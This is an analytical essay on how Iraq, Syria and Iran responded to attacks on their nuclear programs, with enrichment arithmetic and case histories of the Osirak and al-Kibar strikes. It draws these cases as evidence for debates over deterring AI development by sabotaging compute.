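# How states have responded to sabotage of their strategic technology programs, and what this suggests about attacks on AI compute

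## What a state can do when its program is attacked

Sabotage here means any deliberate damage by one state to another's program, whether covert or open, including bombing, malware and the killing of staff. Nuclear programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran have suffered all of these since 1981, mostly in preventive strikes, which aim to stop a capability before it exists. Each government then had to decide whether to retaliate and what to do with the rest of its program. Those decisions now bear on AI policy because *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that rival powers deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. Destroying a rival's AI compute (the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and the data centers that house them) might delay the rival, but it might also start a war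 or lead to a faster and more secret program. Which outcome is more likely depends on how governments behave under attack, and the nuclear cases are the closest evidence available.

### Two routes to a bomb

A fission bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the two require different plants. Plutonium is made in a reactor. Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238, and in the reactor some of those nuclei absorb a neutron and turn into plutonium-239 over hours and days. A second facility, a reprocessing plant, must then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, a 2026 explainer, the physicist John Holdren rates reprocessing as more demanding and more dangerous than enrichment, and harder to conceal.

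The uranium route to a bomb does not require a reactor. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction by itself. Most power reactors need about 5 percent, and bomb designers prefer more than 90. To raise the share, a plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more. The heavier uranium-238 moves toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas so little, operators link hundreds or thousands of them into cascades, where each machine passes its enriched gas to the next.

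The number of sites an attacker must destroy varies by program. A reactor is one large building that a single raid can destroy. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann writes that Iraq and Syria each had one main chokepoint when Israel bombed them. For Iran, he lists six sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy, including two enrichment plants.

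### Why 60 percent is nearly the end of the road

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, or SWU. The work a plant does is the number of centrifuges multiplied by the separating power of each and the time they run. The work needed to make a given amount of product depends on the concentration of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the waste.

Most of the work comes early, because most of the unwanted uranium-238 leaves early. By Holdren's figures, a kilogram of uranium at 93 percent takes 232 kilograms of natural uranium as feed, but only 1.55 kilograms of uranium that already stands at 60 percent. Producing each kilogram of that 60 percent material cost 127 SWU. Going the rest of the way costs 5.3 SWU per kilogram of final product. So the share of the work already done at 60 percent is

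(1.55 × 127) ÷ (1.55 × 127 + 5.3) = 197 ÷ 202 ≈ 97 percent.

The same effect appears at lower enrichment levels. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this means an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Carlson (2024), in *HALEU*, estimates that producing one significant quantity at weapon grade takes 5,370 SWU from natural uranium, 835 from ordinary reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent, and 345 from fuel enriched to 19.75 percent.

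This arithmetic matters for Iran, which the IAEA estimates held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent when Israel and the United States began bombing in June 2025. Goldston (2026), in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, calculates that Iran had spent about 55,330 SWU on that stock and would need only 564 more to bring it to 90 percent. That is 1 percent of the total, compared with Holdren's 3 percent. Goldston's target is 90 percent instead of 93, and his numbers fit a plant that leaves a good deal of uranium-235 in the waste, which saves work but wastes material. This also explains why he gets fuel for nine weapons, while Murphy (2026), in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, gives ten.

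By Goldston's figures, a single cascade of 175 Iranian IR-6 centrifuges, starting from the stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, could produce enough material for one weapon every 25 days. An attack that destroys nearly every centrifuge but misses the stock and a few machines therefore leaves Iran able to complete the final and shortest stage of enrichment. Iran could even skip that stage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Entering Dangerous, Uncharted Waters* argues that 60 percent enrichment is enough for a relatively compact explosive. Iran would still have to build the weapon, and Holdren says respectable estimates of how long that would take range from a month to a year.

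### Inspectors and the treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their nuclear weapons. All the others promise not to make or acquire any, and to let the IAEA check. As of December 2021, the IAEA counted 191 parties to the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan were not among them. Israel, which has carried out most of the peacetime attacks on nuclear programs, has never taken on the obligation it accuses other states of breaking.

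Under safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and inspectors check the declaration. They compare the state's records with what they find, take samples, seal containers and leave cameras running. According to the IAEA's booklet *IAEA Safeguards* (2015), the agency applied more than 23,000 seals in 2014 and carried out more than 2,700 inspections and design checks. Inspectors cannot physically prevent a state from diverting uranium, but they can notice early and tell other governments.

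For two decades, IAEA inspectors looked mainly at what states had declared. Discoveries in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s showed that this worked poorly against governments with undeclared sites. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

Safeguards have not protected programs from attack. Osirak, the French-supplied Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981, was under safeguards at the time, and inspectors had access to all of Iran's declared sites until the bombing in June 2025. A government in that position may well question what it gained by allowing inspections. Shutting inspectors out or leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is one of the easiest responses, since it requires no centrifuges or missiles. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported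 on November 13 that Iranian legislators were discussing leaving the treaty.

### Hitting back, and what happens to the program

Retaliation is harm that the targeted state does to the attacker or its allies in response. A state may choose not to retaliate, or it may respond in kind by striking the attacker's own nuclear sites. After Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, Libya sought Iraqi and Soviet help for a strike on Israel's reactor at Dimona but found little interest. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, and none came close. It is doubtful that the missiles were retaliation for the 1981 raid, since ten years had passed and Iraq was fighting a different war. A state may also retaliate elsewhere, against a less protected target or through hackers and allied militias. American officials who weighed a strike on Iran had to consider that Iran might close the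 Strait of Hormuz, the sea lane for Gulf oil. Finally, a state may respond with open war.

What the state does with the program is a separate matter. It can:

- give up the goal;
- pause, keeping the people and the material, which can shade into nuclear hedging (staying able to build a weapon quickly without building one);
- rebuild what it lost;
- hide, by dispersing the work, burying it or shutting out inspectors;
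- accelerate, by giving the program more money, staff or political commitment than it would otherwise have had.

A state can combine several of these responses. Michael Eisenstadt, writing about a possible strike on Iran, expected the government to rebuild and hide its program at the same time. He thought it might put small centrifuge plants in residential areas or industrial parks, but would more likely use deeply buried halls. Germany tried something similar in the Second World War. Its nuclear program depended on a plant in occupied Norway for heavy water, which some reactors need to slow their neutrons. The plant lost a few months' production after an Allied bombing raid in November 1943. In 1944 Germany tried to ship the heavy water and equipment out of Norway, but saboteurs sank the ferry.

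A state can combine any form of retaliation with any decision about its program. One government may stay silent toward the attacker while spending heavily on a secret plant. Another may fire missiles the same week but stop enrichment for years, because the strikes satisfied its public and it has run out of machines. Whether a state retaliates is therefore weak evidence of whether its program has ended or is accelerating. A government that pauses its program because it lacks money or is at war may also accelerate it once it has money and is at peace.

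### The counterfactual problem

Whether an attack delayed or accelerated a program depends on how the program would have gone without the attack, which nobody can observe. An attack also tends to slow a program in some ways and speed it up in others.

Iraq is the standard example. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which reconstructs the program from new Iraqi sources, found that the 1981 raid triggered a covert weapons effort where none had existed. The raid also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Whether a raid delays a bomb overall depends partly on how the state responds. Suppose a hypothetical program needs ten more years and a raid destroys four years' worth of work. If the government then triples the budget and saves three years, the net delay is one year. If it saves six, the state gets the bomb two years early, even though the raid destroyed all its targets.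 If the state would never have built a bomb without the raid, the effect can't be measured in years because there is no original completion date to compare against.

The same dispute followed the strikes of June 2025. Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* recalled that American intelligence had consistently judged Iran not to be working on a weapon. It argued that Israel had set Iran's program back only slightly, and probably temporarily, while raising the long-run risk. Chatham House's *Israel’s strikes might accelerate Iran’s race towards nuclear weapons* argued that the strikes would strengthen the position of officials who had always wanted a bomb as a deterrent. On the other side, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025), though critical of Israeli policy, credited the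 raids of 1981 and 2007 with setting back the Iraqi and Syrian programs. These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because one side is mostly counting lost equipment and the other is mostly judging intentions.

Rebuilding equipment is hard by itself. Early intelligence estimates of how long the June 2025 strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from several months to a few years at most. Iran Watch estimated that if Iran could recover most of its nuclear material and some centrifuges, it could produce weapon-grade uranium in under a month once new sites and cascades were in place. If it could recover little or nothing, the estimate was several years.

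Other events also complicate the comparison. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear program after Osirak, so part of any delay came from losing a supplier rather than from the bombing. The Gulf War then interrupted the covert program, so we can only guess when it would have finished.

Attackers also choose which programs to strike. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief also by Braut-Hegghammer, observes that states had struck enemies suspected of developing a nuclear option but had left alone those on the threshold of a weapon. She suggests that the effect of an attack depends heavily on how advanced the program is. A state with little infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and give up. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild sooner, and has more reason to because money and careers are invested in the program. She expects mixed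 results for programs in between. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and the three clear cases available at the time could hardly support more than that. If she is right, successful attacks on young programs are weak evidence of what bombing a mature one would do.

The most useful evidence is the targeted state's own records of budgets, staff numbers and orders from before and after the attack. Outsiders have gained access to Iraq's records but not to most of Iran's.

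### The main cases

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars, when the two sides were already fighting, so it makes little sense to ask whether the target retaliated. As of January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps had found only two peacetime strikes, both by Israel (*Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, 2012). That count excludes the covert campaign against Iran. The Citizen's *From Osirak to Natanz*, an opinion piece, lists five Iranian scientists killed between 2007 and 2012 and the Stuxnet malware, reportedly developed jointly by the United States and Israel.

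A state's options depend partly on whether the attacker admits responsibility. If nobody claims an explosion, the government can call it an accident or deny that there was anything at the site, and so avoid having to retaliate to satisfy its public. Iraq could not do this in 1981, because the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, publicly defended the raid on its nuclear reactor, saying it had prevented another Holocaust.

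| Date | Target | Means | Did the attacker admit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–1944 | Norsk Hydro heavy water plant, German-occupied Norway | Commandos, bombers, sinking of a ferry | Part of an open war |
| June 1981 | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Israeli air raid | Yes |
| From March 1984 | Bushehr power plant, Iran, then under construction | Iraqi air raids | Part of an open war |
| 1991 | Tuwaitha research center and other sites, Iraq | US bombing | Yes, in an open war |
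| January 1993 | Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, Iraq | US cruise missiles | Yes |
| September 2007 | al-Kibar reactor, Syria | Israeli air raid | Not until 2018 |
| 2007–2012 and 2020 | Iranian nuclear scientists | Assassination | No |
| 2010 | Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | Stuxnet malware | No |
| June 2025 | Iran's three known working enrichment plants and other nuclear sites | Israeli and US air strikes | Yes, both states |
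| From February 28, 2026 | Iran, in a wider war | US and Israeli attack | Yes, both states |

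## Iraq after the bombing of the Osirak reactor, 1981 to 1991

Osirak was a research reactor that France was building for Iraq at Tuwaitha, a nuclear center outside Baghdad. Eight Israeli F-16s bombed it on June 7, 1981, before it had started up. The attack lasted less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Iraq did not strike back. That September its president, Saddam Hussein, turned to a secret nuclear weapons program, which continued until the Gulf War of 1991. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid kept Iraq from building a bomb or pushed it toward one. Much of the disagreement is about what the reactor could have done if Israel had not bombed it.

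### What the reactor could have made

Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor that would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to the political scientist Dan Reiter in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to supply a materials-test reactor instead, a type engineers use to test how samples hold up when exposed to neutrons.

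Osirak was a poor plutonium producer. Its core sat in a pool of ordinary water, which absorbs many of the neutrons that might otherwise turn uranium-238 into plutonium. The fuel France had agreed to supply was uranium enriched to 93 percent, which contains little uranium-238. To make plutonium in any quantity, Iraq would have had to load natural uranium into empty positions in the core, or surround the core with a blanket of it, and then reprocess that uranium.

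Estimates of Osirak's plutonium yield differed by a factor of ten. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kilograms, so each estimate implies a minimum time to produce enough for one bomb, not counting the time needed to extract it. The two CIA figures come from a declassified assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), and Reiter collects the others.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 8 kg |
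|---|---|---|
| CIA, natural uranium in empty core positions | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, late 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, with a blanket around the core | up to 10 kg | about 10 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was more skeptical than any of these estimates. It thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to produce enough material for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

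Producing plutonium quickly would have required methods that were easy to notice. The CIA's analysts strongly doubted that Iraq could build a uranium blanket without the IAEA or the French noticing. They also calculated that running the reactor at full power for this purpose would use perhaps six core loads of fuel instead of the usual three or four, and France was the only supplier. Reiter adds that diverting enough material for a single weapon would have required about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods, each weighing up to 20 kilograms, in and out of the pool. French technicians worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports, and IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks. Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated* quotes Sigvard Eklund, then head of the IAEA, as saying that secret activity "would be detected with very high probability."

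Iraq could also have tried to steal the fuel, since uranium enriched to 93 percent is already weapon grade. American analysts in 1979 considered this one of the few routes that could give Iraq a bomb before the mid-1980s. France took precautions that it hid from Iraq. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (Daragahi, 2021) describes a State Department cable about a meeting in Paris in July 1980. A French official told American diplomats at the meeting that France was irradiating the fuel before shipping it, to make it useless for weapons, and would allow only one load into the reactor at a time. Iraq received a single shipment, in 1980, which weighed about 12 kilograms and contained about 11 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half of a significant quantity. France also wanted to replace this fuel with a new type called Caramel, enriched to only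 7 percent.

Some observers doubted that inspection would have worked. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued in 1981 that Iraq could keep inspectors out on a pretext. It had already done so for a few months in 1980, when it claimed that an Iranian air raid had left the plant unsafe. Other critics pointed to wartime blackouts, which could blind a surveillance camera. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on site throughout the 1980 episode and that the IAEA afterward accounted for all the fuel. His reply is convincing as long as many French staff worked at the reactor, but much less so once they had left.

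### What Israel destroyed

The bombs wrecked the reactor's containment vessel and the control room next to it, both above ground. By the CIA's account, many underground components suffered little or no damage, and French engineers could have rebuilt the reactor in one to three years. The nuclear material also survived. According to a British telegram from Baghdad in December 1981, summarized in Nonproarchive's *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179* (2023), two IAEA inspectors had just visited Tuwaitha with unrestricted access and found the radioactive material intact in an underground cellar.

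Israel had destroyed a building and some equipment, but not the fuel or the people who knew how to use it. Iraq's larger loss was its supplier, France. France had said it would consider replacing the reactor, and Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay. A telegram described the talks as slow because the Iraqis seemed unsure where to put the new reactor and what fuel they wanted. France insisted on Caramel, a low-enriched uranium fuel, and had shelved the project by January 1984.

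### Why Iraq did not strike back

Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980, and American intelligence agencies thought the war explained most of Saddam's behavior. The CIA's *Implications of Israeli Attack on Iraq* (1981), an interagency assessment dated July 1, described him as trying to use Arab anger at Israel against Iran. Syria and Libya were Iran's main Arab backers, and he hoped that a common front against Israel would win them over to Iraq's side, or at least embarrass them.

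Saddam's restraint also improved his standing abroad. Iraq accepted a compromise in the UN Security Council, Resolution 487, over the objections of some of its own officials. This undercut the Arab radicals who wanted to retaliate with an oil embargo. In his first public speech after the raid, Saddam left out even his standard criticisms of the United States. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), a reprint of a National Security Archive essay, reports that he and other senior officials came to think the raid had helped Iraq somewhat, because it brought Iraq sympathy and Israel near-universal condemnation. US State Department analysts (1981) recorded that Iraqi diplomats used this sympathy at the IAEA, where they persuaded the board to adopt a resolution within days and then campaigned against Israel for the rest of the year.

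Saddam called on other governments to give the Arabs a nuclear deterrent to match Israel's. CIA analysts thought this drew unwelcome attention to Iraq's own intentions and made its Western suppliers more cautious.

The Scud missiles that Iraq fired toward Israel's nuclear site at Dimona in 1991 are the only later military action that could have been retaliation for Osirak. By then American aircraft had bombed Iraq's nuclear site at Tuwaitha, which gave Iraq a much more recent grievance. Iraq was also already firing missiles at Israeli cities, hoping to draw Israel into the war and split the coalition against Iraq. Osirak may have influenced the choice of Dimona as a target, but Iraq was attacking Israel for other reasons.

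### How far Iraq had got by June 1981

Testimony conflicts on whether Iraq had a weapons program before the raid, and therefore on whether the raid started one or only sped one up. Saddam called the French deal, in September 1975, the first step toward "an Arab atomic weapon." Reiter also reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to break Iraq's NPT commitments and build a bomb, but the source for that order is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose reliability is in dispute. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with Hamza, later concluded that Hamza had "started exaggerating his experiences in Iraq." Another Iraqi scientist, Imad Khadduri, insists that there was no weapons program until after the Israeli attack.

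American intelligence analysts were also unsure whether Iraq was set on a weapon. In an October 1979 report, they said they had "no hard evidence" that it was, but inferred a covert aim from the size of its nuclear purchases (Wilson Center, 1979).

The imprisonment of Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, weighs against an urgent program. He had been held since 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition, and a ruler in a hurry for a bomb would probably have found a way to use him. This fits Braut-Hegghammer's finding that the covert program began only after the raid. In her brief for the Belfer Center, she writes that Iraq meant to learn on Osirak so that it could run a larger reactor outside safeguards if it ever obtained one. If so, Iraq before June 1981 was working toward the option of a bomb, slowly and mostly in the open, which fits both Saddam's boast and his scientists'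 denials.

### The secret program

Saddam brought Jafar back in September 1981. By Jafar's account, Saddam asked him why Israel could have nuclear weapons when Iraq could not, and said that Iraq would never hold off Israeli attacks without a deterrent. He told Jafar that the goal was now to build a weapon in secret.

Iraq then had to decide whether to stay in the NPT. The raid gave it an excuse to leave in protest, but Jafar argued that Iraq's enemies would take withdrawal as proof of its intentions. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he recalled saying. Iraq stayed, and IAEA inspectors kept confirming that the reactor was in ruins and the French fuel was in place, while the weapons work continued elsewhere. The government also asked the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, how to protect factories from another air raid. Soviet advisers taught the Iraqis to disperse and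 disguise plants, and to put up buildings that workers could repair quickly after a bombing.

The deception worked for years. In June 1983, about 21 months after Jafar's return, CIA analysts wrote that they saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq," although they noticed more interest in secrecy and security. They thought Iraq could not make the material for a weapon before the 1990s, and then only if a foreign supplier sold it a sizable reactor. They were about right on the date but wrong in their reasoning, because Iraq had begun to look for a route that needed no reactor.

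Iraqi scientists tried several methods of enriching uranium, mainly electromagnetic separation and the gas centrifuge. Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones curve more sharply and land in a separate collector. Enrichment suited Iraq after the raid because no single supplier could block it and the plants were not obvious targets for bombers. *Osirak Revisited* (Lewis, 2005) quotes the Duelfer Report, the findings of the American team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion. According to the report, the raid and Iraq's failure to replace the reactor "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" by the mid-1980s.

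Iraq kept pursuing plutonium for several years after the bombing. In 1985, after France had declined to rebuild Osirak, Iraq began Project 182, a plan for a secret reactor that would use heat exchangers, pumps and generators salvaged from the bombed one. The project never got past theoretical studies, and Iraq dropped it in 1988, at least partly because electromagnetic separation was competing for the same resources.

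According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. These are the figures people most often cite as proof that the bombing backfired, but Reiter does not say which years the totals cover or whether they are annual. The National Security Archive's essay reprinted by Shafaq News describes a government so strained by the war with Iran that it had little to spend on nuclear research, which suggests that much of the growth came late in the decade. Spending is also a poor measure of commitment when the task has changed. Before 1981 Iraq was buying a finished reactor from France, and afterward it was trying to master enrichment mostly by itself. The extra billions reflect both Saddam's greater determination and the higher cost of that work.

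The money bought progress. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its engineers had one working centrifuge, could make more, and planned to build a secret plant with 1,000 of them. West German technology had been essential, even though suppliers had become more cautious after the raid. Jafar estimated that year that the plant would be ready in 1993 or 1994. Iraq would then have had enough enriched uranium for one bomb, and would have produced about 10 kilograms more each year. Albright later estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995, and for three a year from 1997.

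### The dispute over what the raid achieved

Israeli leaders have claimed from the start that the raid saved their country. In a statement of June 9, 1981, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration* (1981), the government called Osirak a disguised bomb factory with Israel as the target. The claim became much more popular after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In September 1990 the Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial* reported that Israeli specialists were convinced that, without the raid, Iraq would already have made enough plutonium at Osirak for nuclear weapons. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making the job easier. By 2002 the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak was claiming that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years.

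Early Israeli analysis was more modest. JTA's *Study Shows Israel Gained Precious Time by Bombing Iraqi Nuke Reactor* reports that Shai Feldman of Tel Aviv University thought the raid had gained three or four years. Without it, he expected Iraq to have a crude nuclear capability by 1985 and deliverable weapons by the end of the 1980s. On Feldman's figures, a four-year delay moves the first date to 1989, so Iraq could still have had a crude device before it invaded Kuwait. The same delay moves the second date to about 1993, which supports the popular claim that the raid spared the coalition a nuclear Iraq in 1991. That claim therefore holds only if the delay was longer than four years or if a crude device does not count.

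Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the raid's ablest defender, makes a better argument. He attributes Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 to the raid, which forced it to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment. The switch, he argues, used up resources and raised problems that Iraqi engineers could not solve. Reiter answers that Tamsett assumes an output of 25 kilograms of plutonium a year from Osirak, three times even the Israeli estimate. Reiter also argues that Iraq would have lacked a weapon in 1991 by either route, because its scientists had still not mastered the explosive lenses that compress the core, the neutron source that starts the reaction, or a warhead small enough for a missile.

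Reiter concludes that the raid did not substantially delay Iraq's program and may have hastened it, by strengthening Saddam's commitment and moving the work out of inspectors' sight. Richard Betts agreed in *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006), as did Lewis after checking Reiter's footnotes. Lewis found the Iraqi scientists unanimous that Osirak was never part of a secret weapons program, which slightly overstates their agreement. Hamza had written with Albright in 1998 that the Iraqis believed they could outwit the inspectors, though by 2003 he conceded that "it was difficult to cheat using that reactor."

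Braut-Hegghammer finds that the bombing had mixed effects, agreeing with Tamsett that it left Iraq with a harder technical route and with Reiter that it gave Saddam new determination. She describes the program that followed as grossly inefficient but judges that it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability within ten years.

American diplomats had come close to this view within weeks. The State Department's intelligence branch wrote, in an assessment dated August 17, 1981 and quoted by Daragahi, that the bombing had temporarily set Iraq back by limiting its access to materials and technical help. It added that the bombing might have "heightened Iraq's interest in eventually acquiring a nuclear weapons capability." Saddam recalled Jafar the following month.

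### Two timelines

Suppose that Israel had not attacked and that the reactor had started up in January 1982. If Iraq had diverted plutonium from the first day without being caught, it would have had 8 kilograms by the start of 1983 according to the Israeli estimate, 1984 according to the French, 1986 according to the Iraqi scientists' own, and 1990 according to the lower CIA figure. Iraq would still have had to extract the plutonium and build a device.

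The other timeline, which Iraq actually followed, begins with Saddam's order in September 1981. If Jafar's forecast was right and no war had intervened, Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for its first bomb in 1993 or 1994. Compared with the first timeline, the raid delayed Iraq's supply of bomb material by between three and eleven years.

That result holds only if Iraq could have diverted the fuel "without being caught." If the French or the IAEA had detected the diversion, France could have stopped supplying fuel, and the reactor would have produced little or nothing. In that case the first timeline has no end date, and the raid delayed nothing. The raid's effect would then depend on when Iraq would have begun secret enrichment without it. If frustration with the inspectors had driven Saddam to it in 1986, the raid brought the Iraqi bomb forward by about five years. If he would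 never have tried, the raid created the danger it was meant to remove. Lewis reduces the argument to this comparison between a reactor under safeguards and a hidden enrichment program, and writes that he would rather have faced the reactor.

For most of the 1980s the evidence supports him. Producing a useful amount of plutonium required changes that French technicians could hardly have missed, and every year of operation required more French fuel. The later years are less certain because Iraq had agreed to admit the French technicians only until 1989, as Reiter mentions in a note. After that, detection would have depended on IAEA visits, cameras and the fuel accounts. Two years of undisturbed work before the Gulf War would have produced 2 kilograms of plutonium at the CIA's lower rate, enough for a quarter of a bomb, or 16 kilograms at the Israeli rate, enough for two bombs.

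Detection also stops a government only if it fears the consequences, and in August 1990 Saddam stopped fearing them. After invading Kuwait, he ordered a crash program to make a single weapon from the highly enriched uranium that Iraq held under safeguards. This is the best evidence against relying on inspectors, because he was willing to break safeguards outright once he expected a war. But it also shows how much the French limits mattered, since the fuel France had delivered was too little for a bomb by the IAEA's measure. A cautious supplier would have kept it below that amount whether or not Israel had bombed the reactor.

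The coalition cut both timelines short when it went to war with Iraq in January 1991, two or three years before Jafar expected his centrifuge plant to be ready. Its aircraft heavily damaged Tuwaitha but missed much of the program, because their governments did not know its extent. After the war, IAEA and UN inspectors uncovered the program using rights of access that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated Iraq.

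## Syria after the bombing of the al-Kibar reactor, 2007 onward

On September 6, 2007, Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in Syria's eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. Syria did not strike back, just as Iraq had not when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Iraq later restarted its program, but Syria does not seem to have done so. President Bashar al-Assad denied that the reactor had ever existed, and his government maintained that denial until it fell in December 2024. Inspectors have since found much of what it hid, including 73 metric tons of uranium metal.

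### The reactor and its builders

Al-Kibar was much better suited to making plutonium than Osirak was. It was designed to run on natural uranium, with graphite to slow the neutrons and carbon dioxide gas to carry off the heat. A reactor of this kind makes plutonium in its ordinary fuel, without the extra uranium that Osirak would have needed. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) estimated its heat output at 25 megawatts or more, about the same as the reactor at Yongbyon in North Korea. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called the design "very efficient" at producing weapons material and said Syria had almost finished building the reactor.

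*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) is the fullest American account of North Korea's role. The unnamed officials dated nuclear cooperation between the two countries to about 1997 and the start of construction to 2001. They had photographs from inside the building showing that the openings for control rods and fuel matched those in North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Another photograph showed the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant in Syria with the head of the Syrian Atomic Energy Commission. When a journalist objected that the design came from an old British reactor that Syria could have copied alone, the officials pointed to Syrian and North Korean contacts at the site. They thought North Korea had helped Syria for cash.

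The officials were certain that the building was a reactor, but at the time of the strike they had only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it. They had low confidence that it was for weapons, because they had found no reprocessing plant and no work on a warhead. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) collects Israeli and Syrian claims that Iran paid for the reactor, but neither the IAEA nor the US government has confirmed them.

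### The strike and the cover-up

Eight Israeli aircraft dropped 17 tons of explosives on the reactor building shortly after midnight. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky 2012), based on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials, reports that the raid killed at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen. Syria had not yet loaded fuel, though the American officials thought the reactor was weeks or months from starting.

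The Syrian state news agency announced that air defenses had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped some munitions in the desert and hurt nobody. Three weeks later, Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building. He said Syria reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb." His ambassador to the United Nations kept insisting that Israel had bombed nothing. In April 2008, Assad asked whether anyone would leave a nuclear site without anti-aircraft guns (Associated Press, 2008). But a government might well have left such a site undefended in the hope that satellites would overlook it.

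Meanwhile, workers were clearing the site. They covered the ruin with tarpaulins, did much of the work at night, and took out equipment. They blew up the rest on October 10 and had buried it by the end of the month. The demolition partly backfired because it removed the light outer walls and exposed the heavy concrete around the reactor to satellites. Syria then put up a metal-framed building on the spot, which American analysts thought was meant mainly to discourage digging. It also connected the reactor's water pumps to a treatment plant about five kilometers away, and later told inspectors that the pumps had served that plant.

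IAEA inspectors visited al-Kibar once, for a day in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium in their samples. Syria said the uranium came from Israel's missiles, which the IAEA thought unlikely given the shape and distribution of the particles. Syria also said that the building had been for missiles and that its safeguards obligations did not cover a military site, although its agreement contains no such exemption. It refused to let inspectors return or to show them three other sites that they suspected of links to the reactor. It was more helpful on a smaller matter, unexplained uranium at a declared research reactor, and let inspectors visit a related plant at Homs in April 2011.

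In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building at al-Kibar was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. On June 9 the agency's board found Syria in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council (World Nuclear News, *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*).

### Why Assad did not retaliate

Israeli planners had hoped for this silence and designed the raid to encourage it. According to Makovsky, psychologists who had profiled Assad for years advised the Israeli military that he might let the attack pass if Israel did not corner him by claiming it. Israeli officials called this leeway a "zone of denial." A public quarrel over the raid would expose that Assad had hidden the reactor in breach of his obligations to the IAEA. If Syrians did not know that Israel had humiliated their president, they would not expect him to take revenge.

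Israel therefore chose the smaller of two plans for an air strike, said nothing afterward, and asked Egypt and Jordan to say nothing either. In Washington, Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's role, but Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wanted to protect the nuclear talks with North Korea and persuaded the administration to keep quiet. When it spoke publicly in April 2008, an official said that early publicity would have put Syria under "great pressure to retaliate."

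The Israeli cabinet did not treat the theory as certain. Ehud Barak, the defense minister, wanted to delay the raid so that the army could prepare for a Syrian response, and ministers amended the order by hand to acknowledge that the raid might lead to war. Israel had other reasons to keep quiet. The Forward mentions legal objections to an unprovoked strike and the risk that boasting would embarrass Israel's discreet partners in Turkey and Jordan.

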